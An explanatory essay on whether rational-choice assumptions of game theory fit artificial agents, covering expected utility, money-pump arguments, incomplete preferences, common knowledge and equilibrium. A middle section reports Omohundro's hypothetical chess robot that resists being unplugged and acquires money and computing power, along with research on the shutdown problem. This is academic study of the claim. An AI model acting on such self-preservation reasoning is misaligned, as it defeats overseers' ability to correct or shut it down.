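# Do rational-choice assumptions hold in strategic interaction with artificial agents?

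## What does game theory assume about the players?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944. Most of its results rest on two assumptions about the participants, called players. First, each player chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which means roughly the best average result by that player's own standards. Second, it is common knowledge that they choose this way, meaning that all the players know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. Economists adopted both assumptions with people and firms in mind. Some players are now computer programs, and it is not obvious whether the assumptions fit programs better or worse than they fit people.

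The second assumption addresses a difficulty that arises when someone acts on other reasoning players rather than on a passive world. The economist Kaushik Basu illustrates it with an Indian tale in Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*. Monkeys steal a hat seller's stock. He throws down his own hat in anger, and they imitate him, so he recovers everything. Fifty years later his grandson loses his hats to monkeys under the same tree and tries the same trick. One monkey climbs down, takes the last hat, slaps him and asks whether he thinks that only he has a grandfather. The grandson had assumed that the monkeys' responses were fixed, when they were reasoning about him.

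### Games, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of the players, the strategies available to each, and a utility function for each, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the player's preferences. The number a player receives at an outcome is the payoff. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might meet, though in a game where everyone moves once and simultaneously, it is just an action. Moves are simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the others' choices, so two firms can move simultaneously even if they fix their marketing plans months apart.

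The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two robbers but can prove only that they stole the getaway car. They offer each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets ten years; if both confess, each gets five years; if both stay silent, each gets two. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the partner) and confessing as defecting. With the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), and with Ann's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

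| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann does not know what Bob will do. Her belief is an assignment of probabilities to his strategies, and the expected utility of a strategy *s* is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*s*) = Σ p(*t*) × u(*s*, *t*)

The sum runs over everything the other players might do, p(*t*) is the probability Ann gives to their doing *t*, and u(*s*, *t*) is her payoff if she plays *s* and they play *t*. If she thinks Bob will cooperate with probability p, her expected utility from cooperating is 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p. Her expected utility from defecting is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is higher by 1 whatever p is.

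A best response is a strategy with the highest expected utility given a belief about what the other players will do. Defecting is Ann's best response to every belief she could hold about Bob's choice. Cooperating is a strictly dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. This calculation assumes that Bob's choice is independent of Ann's. If Ann thought Bob would match her move, she would compare 3 from mutual cooperation with 1 from mutual defection, and cooperating would have the higher payoff.

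In most games, a player's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet and each must pick one of two cafés without consulting the other. They get 3 each if both pick the first, 1 each if both pick the second and 0 if they miss each other. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to go to either, her expected payoff is 3/2 at the first café and 1/2 at the second, so she should go to the first. If she thinks there is only a 1/6 chance that he will pick the first, her expected payoff is 1/2 there and 5/6 at the second, so she should go to the second. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If meeting at the first café gave her more than 5, she should go there even with a 1/6 chance of finding Bob.

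A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, where both players defect. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. The game is famous because each player gets 1 in equilibrium, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. The café game has an equilibrium at each café, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

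Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose. In equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, and shows heads half the time. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Theorists disagree about whether a mixed strategy describes a player who really randomises or only the opponents' uncertainty about a player who does not. The first reading at least makes practical sense for a program, since a programmer can give it a random-number generator.

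### The two assumptions, separately

Game theory first assumes that each player is rational in a thin sense, meaning that the player chooses an act that maximises expected utility given their own beliefs, whatever their goals are. This assumption applies to each player separately. It demands little of the player's beliefs, so if Ann wants to meet Bob and is certain for no good reason that he will go to a particular café, she is rational to go there. It also doesn't require conscious calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* allows for rationality that natural, cultural or market selection has built into a creature's dispositions, so the idea can apply to a bee or a firm as well as to a person.

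The second assumption, common knowledge of rationality, concerns what the players know about each other. Textbooks often merge the two assumptions. *Game Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, puts both in one clause, alongside a further assumption that the structure of the game is common knowledge. But players can be rational without common knowledge of rationality. For example, two rational drivers approach a junction, the first with a green light and the second with a red. The second will stop. If the first doubts that the second is rational, she brakes at her green light, even though both drivers are acting rationally.

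A fact is common knowledge if it is true, every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. When only the first level of knowledge holds, so that every player knows the fact but nothing further, philosophers speak of mutual knowledge, which is much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, while each thinks that nobody else knows. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

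The gap can change what people do. Suppose several diners have eaten barbecued ribs, and two of them, Ann and Bob, have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face. Everyone can see at least one messy face, so "someone is messy" satisfies K1. It doesn't satisfy K2, because for all Ann knows her own face is clean, and in that case Bob sees no mess at all. Now the cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann infers that Bob must see a messy face and that it can only be hers, so she wipes her face at the second ring. Bob does the same. Every diner already knew what the cook announced, but the announcement still let them work out whether their own faces were messy. Ann's inference also depends on her knowing that Bob would have drawn the right conclusion if he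 had seen only clean faces, which is a small piece of knowledge about his rationality.

Common belief is a weaker version of common knowledge that requires only belief. Unlike knowledge, belief can be false, so a whole group can share a false belief and believe that they share it. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, later regretted it because his analysis had been about belief.

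Basu thinks the assumption of common knowledge is so pervasive that game theorists rarely state it. He expects that they will have to drop it, as mathematicians had to drop the universal set, an idea that seemed natural until it led to paradoxes. This is a minority view, and it depends on what the assumption implies in particular games.

### Why generosity is not a counterexample

A player's utility function is supposed to cover everything the player cares about, so the first assumption doesn't imply that players are selfish or care only about money, as people often think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one who wants only to feed the children of Calcutta and one who wants only to feed those of Bogotá. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It gives the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and the least if each names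 her own. Whatever the other does, each saint does better for the children she cares about by naming her own city, so both do it and the agency gives the least. The saints are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither is selfish.

A game can also look like a Prisoner's Dilemma in dollars without being one for the players. Suppose the numbers in the table above are dollars, and Ann and Bob each care about their combined total. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to Ann, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 4. Cooperating gives her 6 instead of 4 if Bob cooperates and 4 instead of 2 if he defects, so it strictly dominates defecting. Her cooperation shows that she is not a rational maximiser of her own dollars, but she may still be rational.

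If the definition is so broad that any act can count as maximising something, the assumption is empty, and some economists accept a version of that. Following Paul Samuelson's 1938 work, they treat "agents maximise utility" as part of the definition of an agent and leave open which creatures fit it. Requiring consistency over many choices restores some content. A single generous act does not refute the assumption, but a run of choices may fit no single utility function, and a revealed-preference test checks for this. The case for expecting such consistency rests on axioms about preference, which themselves need justification.

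### Describing, advising and designing

The same two assumptions serve three different purposes, and evidence that sinks them for one may leave another untouched.

An economist who uses rational-choice assumptions to describe behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma predicts that rational players will defect, provided the payoffs correctly represent their utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in laboratory versions of the game tend to cooperate at first, so a prediction that treats the money on offer as their whole utility is initially wrong.

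A player whose payoffs really are those in the table does better by defecting, however many other people cooperate, so evidence about how people actually play doesn't change the advice to defect. In other games, the best advice depends on the opponent. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the equilibrium mixture earns an average of 0 against any opponent. But if the opponent shows heads six times in ten, the player who wants a match can earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round by always showing heads. A coach who insisted that the opponent must be playing the equilibrium would recommend the equilibrium mixture, which is safe but earns 0.2 less per round against this opponent.

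The third use is in design. An engineer who builds a trading program decides what it should maximise, so the first assumption becomes a specification that the program may or may not meet. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the field of artificial intelligence as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that rationality is "a shared construct between AI and economics", because both fields work with utility, probability and reasoning about others. If people are poor maximisers, that is no objection to this project and could even be a reason for it. But engineers and economists also design the rules of the game, which economists call mechanism design, and for that work it matters how the people and programs who play by those rules behave.

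Researchers who build groups of learning programs make similar distinctions. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes five research agendas that Shoham and colleagues set out in 2007. The aim of the descriptive agenda is to find models of learning that match how people, animals and organisations behave, while the aim of a prescriptive one is to develop learning algorithms for teams of programs.

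### Three kinds of artificial player

"Artificial agent" covers programs that choose their moves in very different ways.

Some artificial agents compute equilibrium strategies, or close approximations to them, from rules and payoffs that the programmer supplies. Poker solvers are the standard example. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) collected more than 250 million mixed-strategy decisions from a solver for no-limit Texas hold'em to guide language models. Human play was a poor source because people lean heavily towards fixed choices where the equilibrium strategy is mixed. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also secures the best payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent, so the solver doesn't have to assume that its opponent is rational. Games like the two cafés lack that guarantee, and a program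 that has computed both equilibria still has to guess which one the other player will choose.

Other programs learn by trial and error, or reinforcement learning. The programmer supplies a reward signal, and over many rounds the program shifts towards actions that have earned more reward. One such method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. Another learning rule, fictitious play, tracks how often opponents have chosen each action and picks the best response to those frequencies. The frequencies serve as something like a belief about the other players, which basic Q-learning lacks. Whether two programs that learn by different rules will settle into an equilibrium with each other is a separate question.

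A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, to choose actions in an environment or a game. The user typically describes the game in words, and the model outputs a move. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that such agents are starting to manage generators, batteries and large buildings that compete in electricity markets. The paper's own results depend on the prompt and the model, which complicates the first assumption. A solver takes payoffs as input and a reinforcement learner has a reward signal, but nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers have to test whether it behaves as though it had a stable one.

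Good play does not settle the question either. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten language models against the exact equilibrium in 27 solved games. One model chose equilibrium actions almost everywhere and played as well as the equilibrium, as far as the tests could measure. The paper also reports repeating the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium randomizes between actions, and no model randomized in the way the equilibrium does. An opponent who noticed this could in principle exploit it.

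The three kinds also overlap. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) mentions Cicero, a 2022 program that combined language with planning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and MARSHAL, a 2025 method that trains language-model agents by having them play games against one another. An agent trained with MARSHAL has learned some of its habits from text and others from reward, and its behaviour in a game may not show which source a habit came from.

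## Why expect an agent to maximise expected utility?

The usual argument for expecting people or programs to act as though they had a utility function starts from a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They showed which patterns of preference amount to maximising expected utility. Philosophers and economists then argue that anyone whose preferences don't fit these patterns can be made to lose money and get nothing in return. For almost twenty years, some AI researchers have used that argument to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

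### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences over lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness. For any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
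- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when the same chance of some third lottery Z is mixed into both.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

People often break the third. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes an experiment in which most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second implies that it is less. This is a version of the Allais paradox.

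The philosopher Johan Gustafsson illustrates a violation of continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) by imagining someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but who won't accept even the smallest risk of death to get the second candy bar.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility. The numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. For example, if an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, we can set u(coffee) = 1 and u(water) = 0, then find the lottery between coffee and water that the agent likes exactly as much as getting tea for sure. If that lottery gives coffee with probability 0.7, then u(tea) = 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with a temperature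 scale, but once we make it, the agent's preferences fix u(tea) at 0.7.

The theorem leaves open how the agent arrives at its choices. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes the claim that an AI system calculates with explicit probabilities and utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did. The theorem supports only the weaker claim. It also leaves open what the agent wants. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such theorems to test and train language models, but warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals. Finally, the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular agent obeys the axioms, and money-pump arguments are supposed to provide that reason.

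### Money pumps

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she lives in Memphis, has $100, and will pay a dollar to move to a city she prefers. A broker moves her to Chicago for a dollar, then to New York for another, then back to Memphis for a third. She is back where she started with $97, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

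This simple version fails if she knows in advance which trades she will be offered. She can then reason backwards from the last offer, which is called backward induction. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second means ending up in Memphis, three dollars poorer. She would rather stay in Chicago, so she refuses the second trade. She has then paid one dollar to live in a city she prefers to Memphis, and nobody has exploited her.

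Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the order of the offers. The broker first asks for a dollar to go away. If she refuses, he offers her a free move to New York, and if she refuses that too, a free move to Chicago. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. She can foresee that she would accept Chicago at the last step, since she prefers it to Memphis. The second offer is therefore a choice between New York and Chicago, and she would take New York. So at the first step she is choosing between Memphis minus a dollar and New York. She prefers Memphis by more than a dollar, so her foresight leads her to pay, even though she could have stayed in Memphis for free by refusing all three offers.

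A similar sequence of offers can take money from an agent with the Allais preferences above. Suppose the agent holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it has an 80% chance of $4,000, so its overall chance of $4,000 is 20%. The broker announces that if the agent reaches the second stage, he will offer to swap the gamble for a certain $3,000, unless the agent pays him a dollar now. The agent knows it would accept the swap, because it prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Refusing to pay therefore turns its ticket into a 25% chance of $3,000, which it likes less than a 20% chance of $4,000. If that difference is worth more than a dollar to the agent, it pays. However the lottery turns out, it is then a dollar poorer than if it had kept the dollar and refused the swap. An agent that satisfied independence would have no reason to pay to prevent its own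 later choice.

Gustafsson considers several versions of the reply that these agents could resolve to refuse every offer, and rejects them all. When the woman in Memphis gets the last offer, she prefers Chicago, so keeping to her plan means choosing against her own preference. If she changes her preferences so that she is happy to keep to the plan, she escapes the pump by giving up the cycle, which is what she should do according to the argument.

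Gustafsson doesn't find a true money pump for continuity. The candy lover would pay the same cent to avoid a 10% risk of death, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. Each cent buys some reduction in risk, so she has no guaranteed loss, though the payments may look foolish. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money-pump argument. I find it hard to see her preferences as chaotic, because she could rank options by the risk of death and use candy only to break ties. That is an orderly way to choose, though no single utility function of the ordinary kind represents it.

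### The prediction for AI systems

Gustafsson asks what a rational agent should prefer, so it doesn't matter to his argument whether anyone ever meets such a broker. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the same reasoning to predict that AI systems able to improve themselves will come to represent their goals as utility functions, whatever their original design. In his talk, he says that competitors in a market profit from finding an agent's inconsistencies, and that natural selection works in a similar way on animals. Both act only on weaknesses that someone is already exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite its own code could look for every possible weakness and remove it in advance. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that having more resources allows a system to become more rational.

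This forecast is interesting largely because of what he thinks follows from it. His example is a robot that maximises the number of chess games it wins. It can't win games while unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it, and it will try to get money and computing power because both help it win.

Bales splits the forecast into three premises: violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump; AI systems about as capable as people won't be open to money pumps; and knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps to predict what it will do. The first premise fails for the continuity axiom, since an AI system could avoid every guaranteed loss and still choose like the candy lover. Harris reports, in a summary of the paper, that Bales also rejects the other two premises.

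### Agents that can't compare some options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the forecast's assumption that agents have complete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he disputes the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems prove any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. He examined the theorems that people cite and found none that prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked both completeness and continuity.

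To see how completeness can fail, suppose an agent must choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But the agent may still have no preference after the dollar is added, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. A single choice can't reveal the gap, because the agent will pick something if it has to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies a related problem with the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values: people usually have to pick one of two answers, and can't report that they find them incomparable.

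Gaps seem to leave an agent open to exploitation. It might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, without choosing against a preference. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it then won't accept the egg minus a dollar. It gives up nothing it prefers by refusing, because it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Thornley also proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. The policy could only do so if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent with foresight would have avoided that position.

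Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for this case. The agent starts with the egg, and the broker makes four offers in order: the egg minus a dollar, the egg minus two dollars, the album, and the album minus a dollar. Again, any acceptance ends the dealing. At the last offer, the agent might either keep the egg or take the album minus a dollar. Refusing the album at the third step therefore risks ending with the album minus a dollar and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album. At the second step, then, it might either accept the egg minus two dollars or refuse and end with the album. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a two-dollar loss and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus a dollar, so it accepts the first offer and pays a dollar to keep the egg.

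An agent with Thornley's policy escapes this pump too. It knows that it won't take the album minus a dollar after refusing the album, or the egg minus two dollars after refusing the egg minus one dollar, so it can safely refuse every trade and keep the egg. Gustafsson objects that the policy makes the agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. He thinks a rational agent should consider only what it can still get, and ignore past options as it would a sunk cost.

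That principle is plausible as advice, though it may not convince people who like to keep to their plans. It is much less plausible as a forecast of how machines will behave. A program can keep a record of what it has refused, and if the record protects it from losses without hindering its goals, competition does not favour deleting the record. Bales nevertheless suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour. This has some merit, because an agent that swaps the egg for the album and then keeps the album looks, over those two choices, just like one that prefers the album.

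Thornley also argues that without completeness the other axioms fail too, because Gustafsson assumes completeness when he defends them. This is true of the full versions of transitivity and independence. But the money pumps against the woman in Memphis and against the Allais preferences don't need completeness. So an agent with gaps in its preferences still has reason to avoid cycles and reversals of that kind, even if no utility function represents all of them.

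Gaps in an agent's preferences may even be useful to its designer. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they have no motive to interfere with the off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance, and that it isn't yet clear how much resistance to shutdown there is to prevent.

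### Does everything maximise something?

A different objection is that the forecast, even if true, rules out almost no behaviour. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that we should model an agent much smarter than us as maximising expected utility, but denies that this makes it dangerous or even gives it goals in the ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to every complete history of the world in which it makes exactly the movements its program dictates, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any behaviour, including that of the woman who keeps paying to travel in circles, if she values the sequence of trips.

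The trick depends on how finely we describe outcomes, and sometimes a finer description is reasonable. The Allais choices violate the axioms if outcomes are only amounts of money, but Koch and colleagues show that they can satisfy the axioms if outcomes also include what the person would have received from the other option. Someone who turns down a certain $3,000 to gamble on $4,000 and gets nothing may feel a regret that someone who loses a long shot doesn't.

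Gustafsson replies that without some limit on such descriptions, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. His limit is that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. For example, he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether someone has money-pumped you. This defends the axioms, but only by adding a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. In revealed-preference tests, researchers instead fix the outcomes beforehand as quantities of goods or money, so that choices can fail the test.

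The prediction that AI systems will maximise expected utility has some content if we assume that they care about results, such as whether a program runs or a trade makes money, because they then have a reason to be consistent about those results. Developers often train AI systems on such results, and this training penalises a system that wastes effort going in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced systems need not become coherent or goal-directed, but that systems that already have goals face some pressure to become so. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends the same view in reply to Shah.

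Even a system that is consistent about results might not behave like the chess robot. Thorstad points out that staying switched on can help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so anyone predicting the agent's behaviour needs to specify which goals it has and how much weight each carries. It is also unclear how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Omohundro himself expects a system to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources, and a system that rarely meets anyone able to exploit a particular inconsistency may have little to gain from fixing it.

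## What follows if rationality is common knowledge?

Common knowledge of rationality lets players rule out some of each other's strategies. In many games several strategies remain, and the players may fail to play a Nash equilibrium even though they have all reasoned correctly. Games with successive moves are harder to analyze, because a player may make a move that common knowledge of rationality had ruled out, and theorists disagree about what the other players should then believe.

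### Repeated elimination

A rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy, since no belief about the other players could make it a best response. Conversely, if no belief makes a strategy a best response, then some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, strictly dominates it. Suppose that, depending on what Bob does, Ann gets 4 or 0 from her first action and 0 or 4 from her second, while her third gives her 1 either way. Neither of the first two always beats the third, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives her an average of 2 whatever Bob does, so the coin toss strictly dominates the third action.

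If Ann also believes that Bob is rational, she can cross out his strictly dominated strategies and look at the smaller game that remains. One of her own strategies that made sense in the full game may be strictly dominated in the smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the following game, where Ann's payoff again comes first:

| | Bob plays l | Bob plays c | Bob plays r |
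|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays x** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann plays z** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob gets 0 from r whatever Ann does, and he always gets more from l, so if he is rational he won't play r. Ann could reasonably choose z if she thought there was a 1/2 chance of r and a 1/4 chance each of l and c, since her expected payoff would be 2 from z, 1.5 from y and 1 from x. But if she believes that Bob is rational, she gives r no probability. Then z is certain to give her 0 while x gives her at least 1, so she won't play z either. The elimination stops there, because x is Ann's best response to l and y is her best response to c, while l is Bob's best response to x and c is his best response to y.

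Crossing out r requires only that Bob is rational. Crossing out z requires that Ann is rational and believes that Bob is. Larger games can take more rounds, each requiring another level of belief about belief, and common belief in rationality includes all of these levels.

In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently built a theory of rational play on the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1987, and Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang in 1988, proved that if players are rational and commonly believe that they are, they use only strategies that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated ones. Conversely, for any game, there are beliefs the players could hold under which every surviving strategy is compatible with rationality and common belief in it. A sharper prediction therefore requires further assumptions about what the players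 believe.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In some games, repeated elimination leaves only one strategy. Suppose several people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and each receives $100 minus a dollar for every point by which they miss two thirds of the average. The average can't be more than 100, so two thirds of it can't be more than 66.7. Anyone who guesses higher would earn more by guessing 66.7, whatever the others do, so 66.7 strictly dominates every higher guess.

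If everyone believes that nobody will guess above 66.7, the target can't be more than 44.4. If everyone also believes that everyone believes this, it can't be more than 29.6, and one more level of belief lowers the limit to 19.8. After *n* rounds of elimination, the highest remaining guess is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 1 at the twelfth round, and only 0 survives every round.

No finite number of levels rules out every guess above 0. If the players are rational and believe that the others are, but believe nothing further about each other's rationality, any guess up to 44.4 remains possible. A rational player who doubts the others' rationality should usually guess well above 0. For example, if she is in a large group and expects an average of 30, she should guess about 20. People in experiments do tend to guess far more than 0.

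The argument is weaker in the more familiar version, where only the closest guess wins a prize. Guesses of 80 and 66.7 then both earn nothing whenever somebody else is closer, so 66.7 only weakly dominates 80 (it is never worse and sometimes better). A player who is certain of losing whatever they guess can rationally guess 80.

We could exclude such guesses by assuming that players are cautious and give some probability to everything the others might do. But repeated elimination requires players to give no probability to the strategies they have eliminated. Larry Samuelson showed this conflict in 1992 with a small game. Ann gets 1 if she plays u, whatever Bob does. If she plays d, she gets 1 if Bob plays l and 0 if he plays r. Bob wants to play l if she plays u, and r if she plays d. A cautious Ann plays u, so Bob plays l. But once Ann is certain that Bob will play l, d is as good for her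 as u, and Bob no longer has a reason to be certain that she will play u.

### What Nash equilibrium requires

Repeated elimination leaves four possible outcomes in the three-by-three game. Two of them, x with l and y with c, are Nash equilibria and give each player 3. But suppose Ann plays x because she expects l, while Bob plays c because he expects y. Ann thinks Bob will play l because he expects x, that he expects x because he thinks she expects l, and so on. Bob reasons the same way about y and c. Both are rational, and neither attributes a mistake to anyone at any level. But each is wrong about what the other will do, so each gets 1 and could have had 3 by switching alone.

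Common knowledge of rationality doesn't give players the correct beliefs about each other's choices that an equilibrium requires. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players are in equilibrium if each is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, because each is then playing a best response to the others' actual choices. This holds even if no player knows that the others are rational.

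Their example carries over to the two cafés, where Ann and Bob get 3 each for meeting at the first café and 1 each for meeting at the second. Suppose each is correctly certain that the other will go to the second. Both go there, which is an equilibrium. But Ann may also think there is a 1/2 chance that Bob considers her equally likely to go to either café. If he does, he should go to the first. Since she is certain that he will go to the second, she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that he is irrational.

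People rarely know exactly what others will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger also consider players who know each other's conjectures (the probabilities each assigns to the other's actions) rather than each other's actions. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know both conjectures. Suppose Bob thinks that Ann might take a certain action. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows that she is rational, so the action must be a best response to her conjecture. The same is true of any action that Ann thinks Bob might take. If we treat the conjectures as mixed strategies, each therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires. The proof assumes only that each player knows these facts, not that they are common knowledge.

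The equilibrium in this result is between the players' conjectures, so their actual choices may not match. If Ann and Bob each think there is a 1/4 chance that the other will go to the first café, each café has an expected payoff of 3/4. Either choice is then rational, so they could easily miss each other.

One person might know another's conjecture, strange as that may seem. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example, though they don't want to make too much of it. A woman buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she knows.

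With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players must know the payoffs and that everyone is rational, their conjectures must be common knowledge, and they must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information.

To see why this last condition matters, suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies while a third player, Carol, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, Ann and Bob each show heads half the time, independently of each other. The bet is worth 1.5, so Carol takes the 2. But suppose Carol agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, yet thinks there is a 3/4 chance that they will match. The bet is then worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it. All of this can be common knowledge, along with everyone's rationality,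 and all the players agree on the chance that Ann or Bob will show heads. The result still isn't an equilibrium, because betting isn't a best response to two independent coins. Carol thinks the coins are correlated and Ann and Bob don't, a difference that a common prior would rule out if the conjectures were common knowledge.

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, doubt that we can usually assume a common prior. The assumption makes sense if the players once had the same information, as when two oil companies study the same published data about a tract of land and then each take a soil sample. Often, though, players' beliefs have differed from the start. Dekel and Gul conclude that there are serious doubts about how to interpret Nash equilibrium in games with more than two players. They allow that learning or evolution might give it a better foundation, but this would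 require a history of play, not just good reasoning.

### Backward induction

In 1740, David Hume gave an early example of reasoning about successive moves, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two farmers whose corn ripens at different times each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once she has helped him. So neither helps the other, and both lose part of their crop.

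Theorists most often examine backward induction with the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s. In a short version with the payoffs from *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998), Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. At each move, the player can take, which ends the game, or pass.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at the first move | 2 | 1 |
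| Bob takes at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| Ann takes at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody takes | 3 | 6 |

At the third move, Ann would get 4 by taking and 3 by passing, so she would take. At the second move, Bob would therefore get 4 by taking and 3 by passing, so he would take. At the first move, Ann would then get 2 by taking and 1 by passing, so she takes at once. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, when they could have had 3 and 6.

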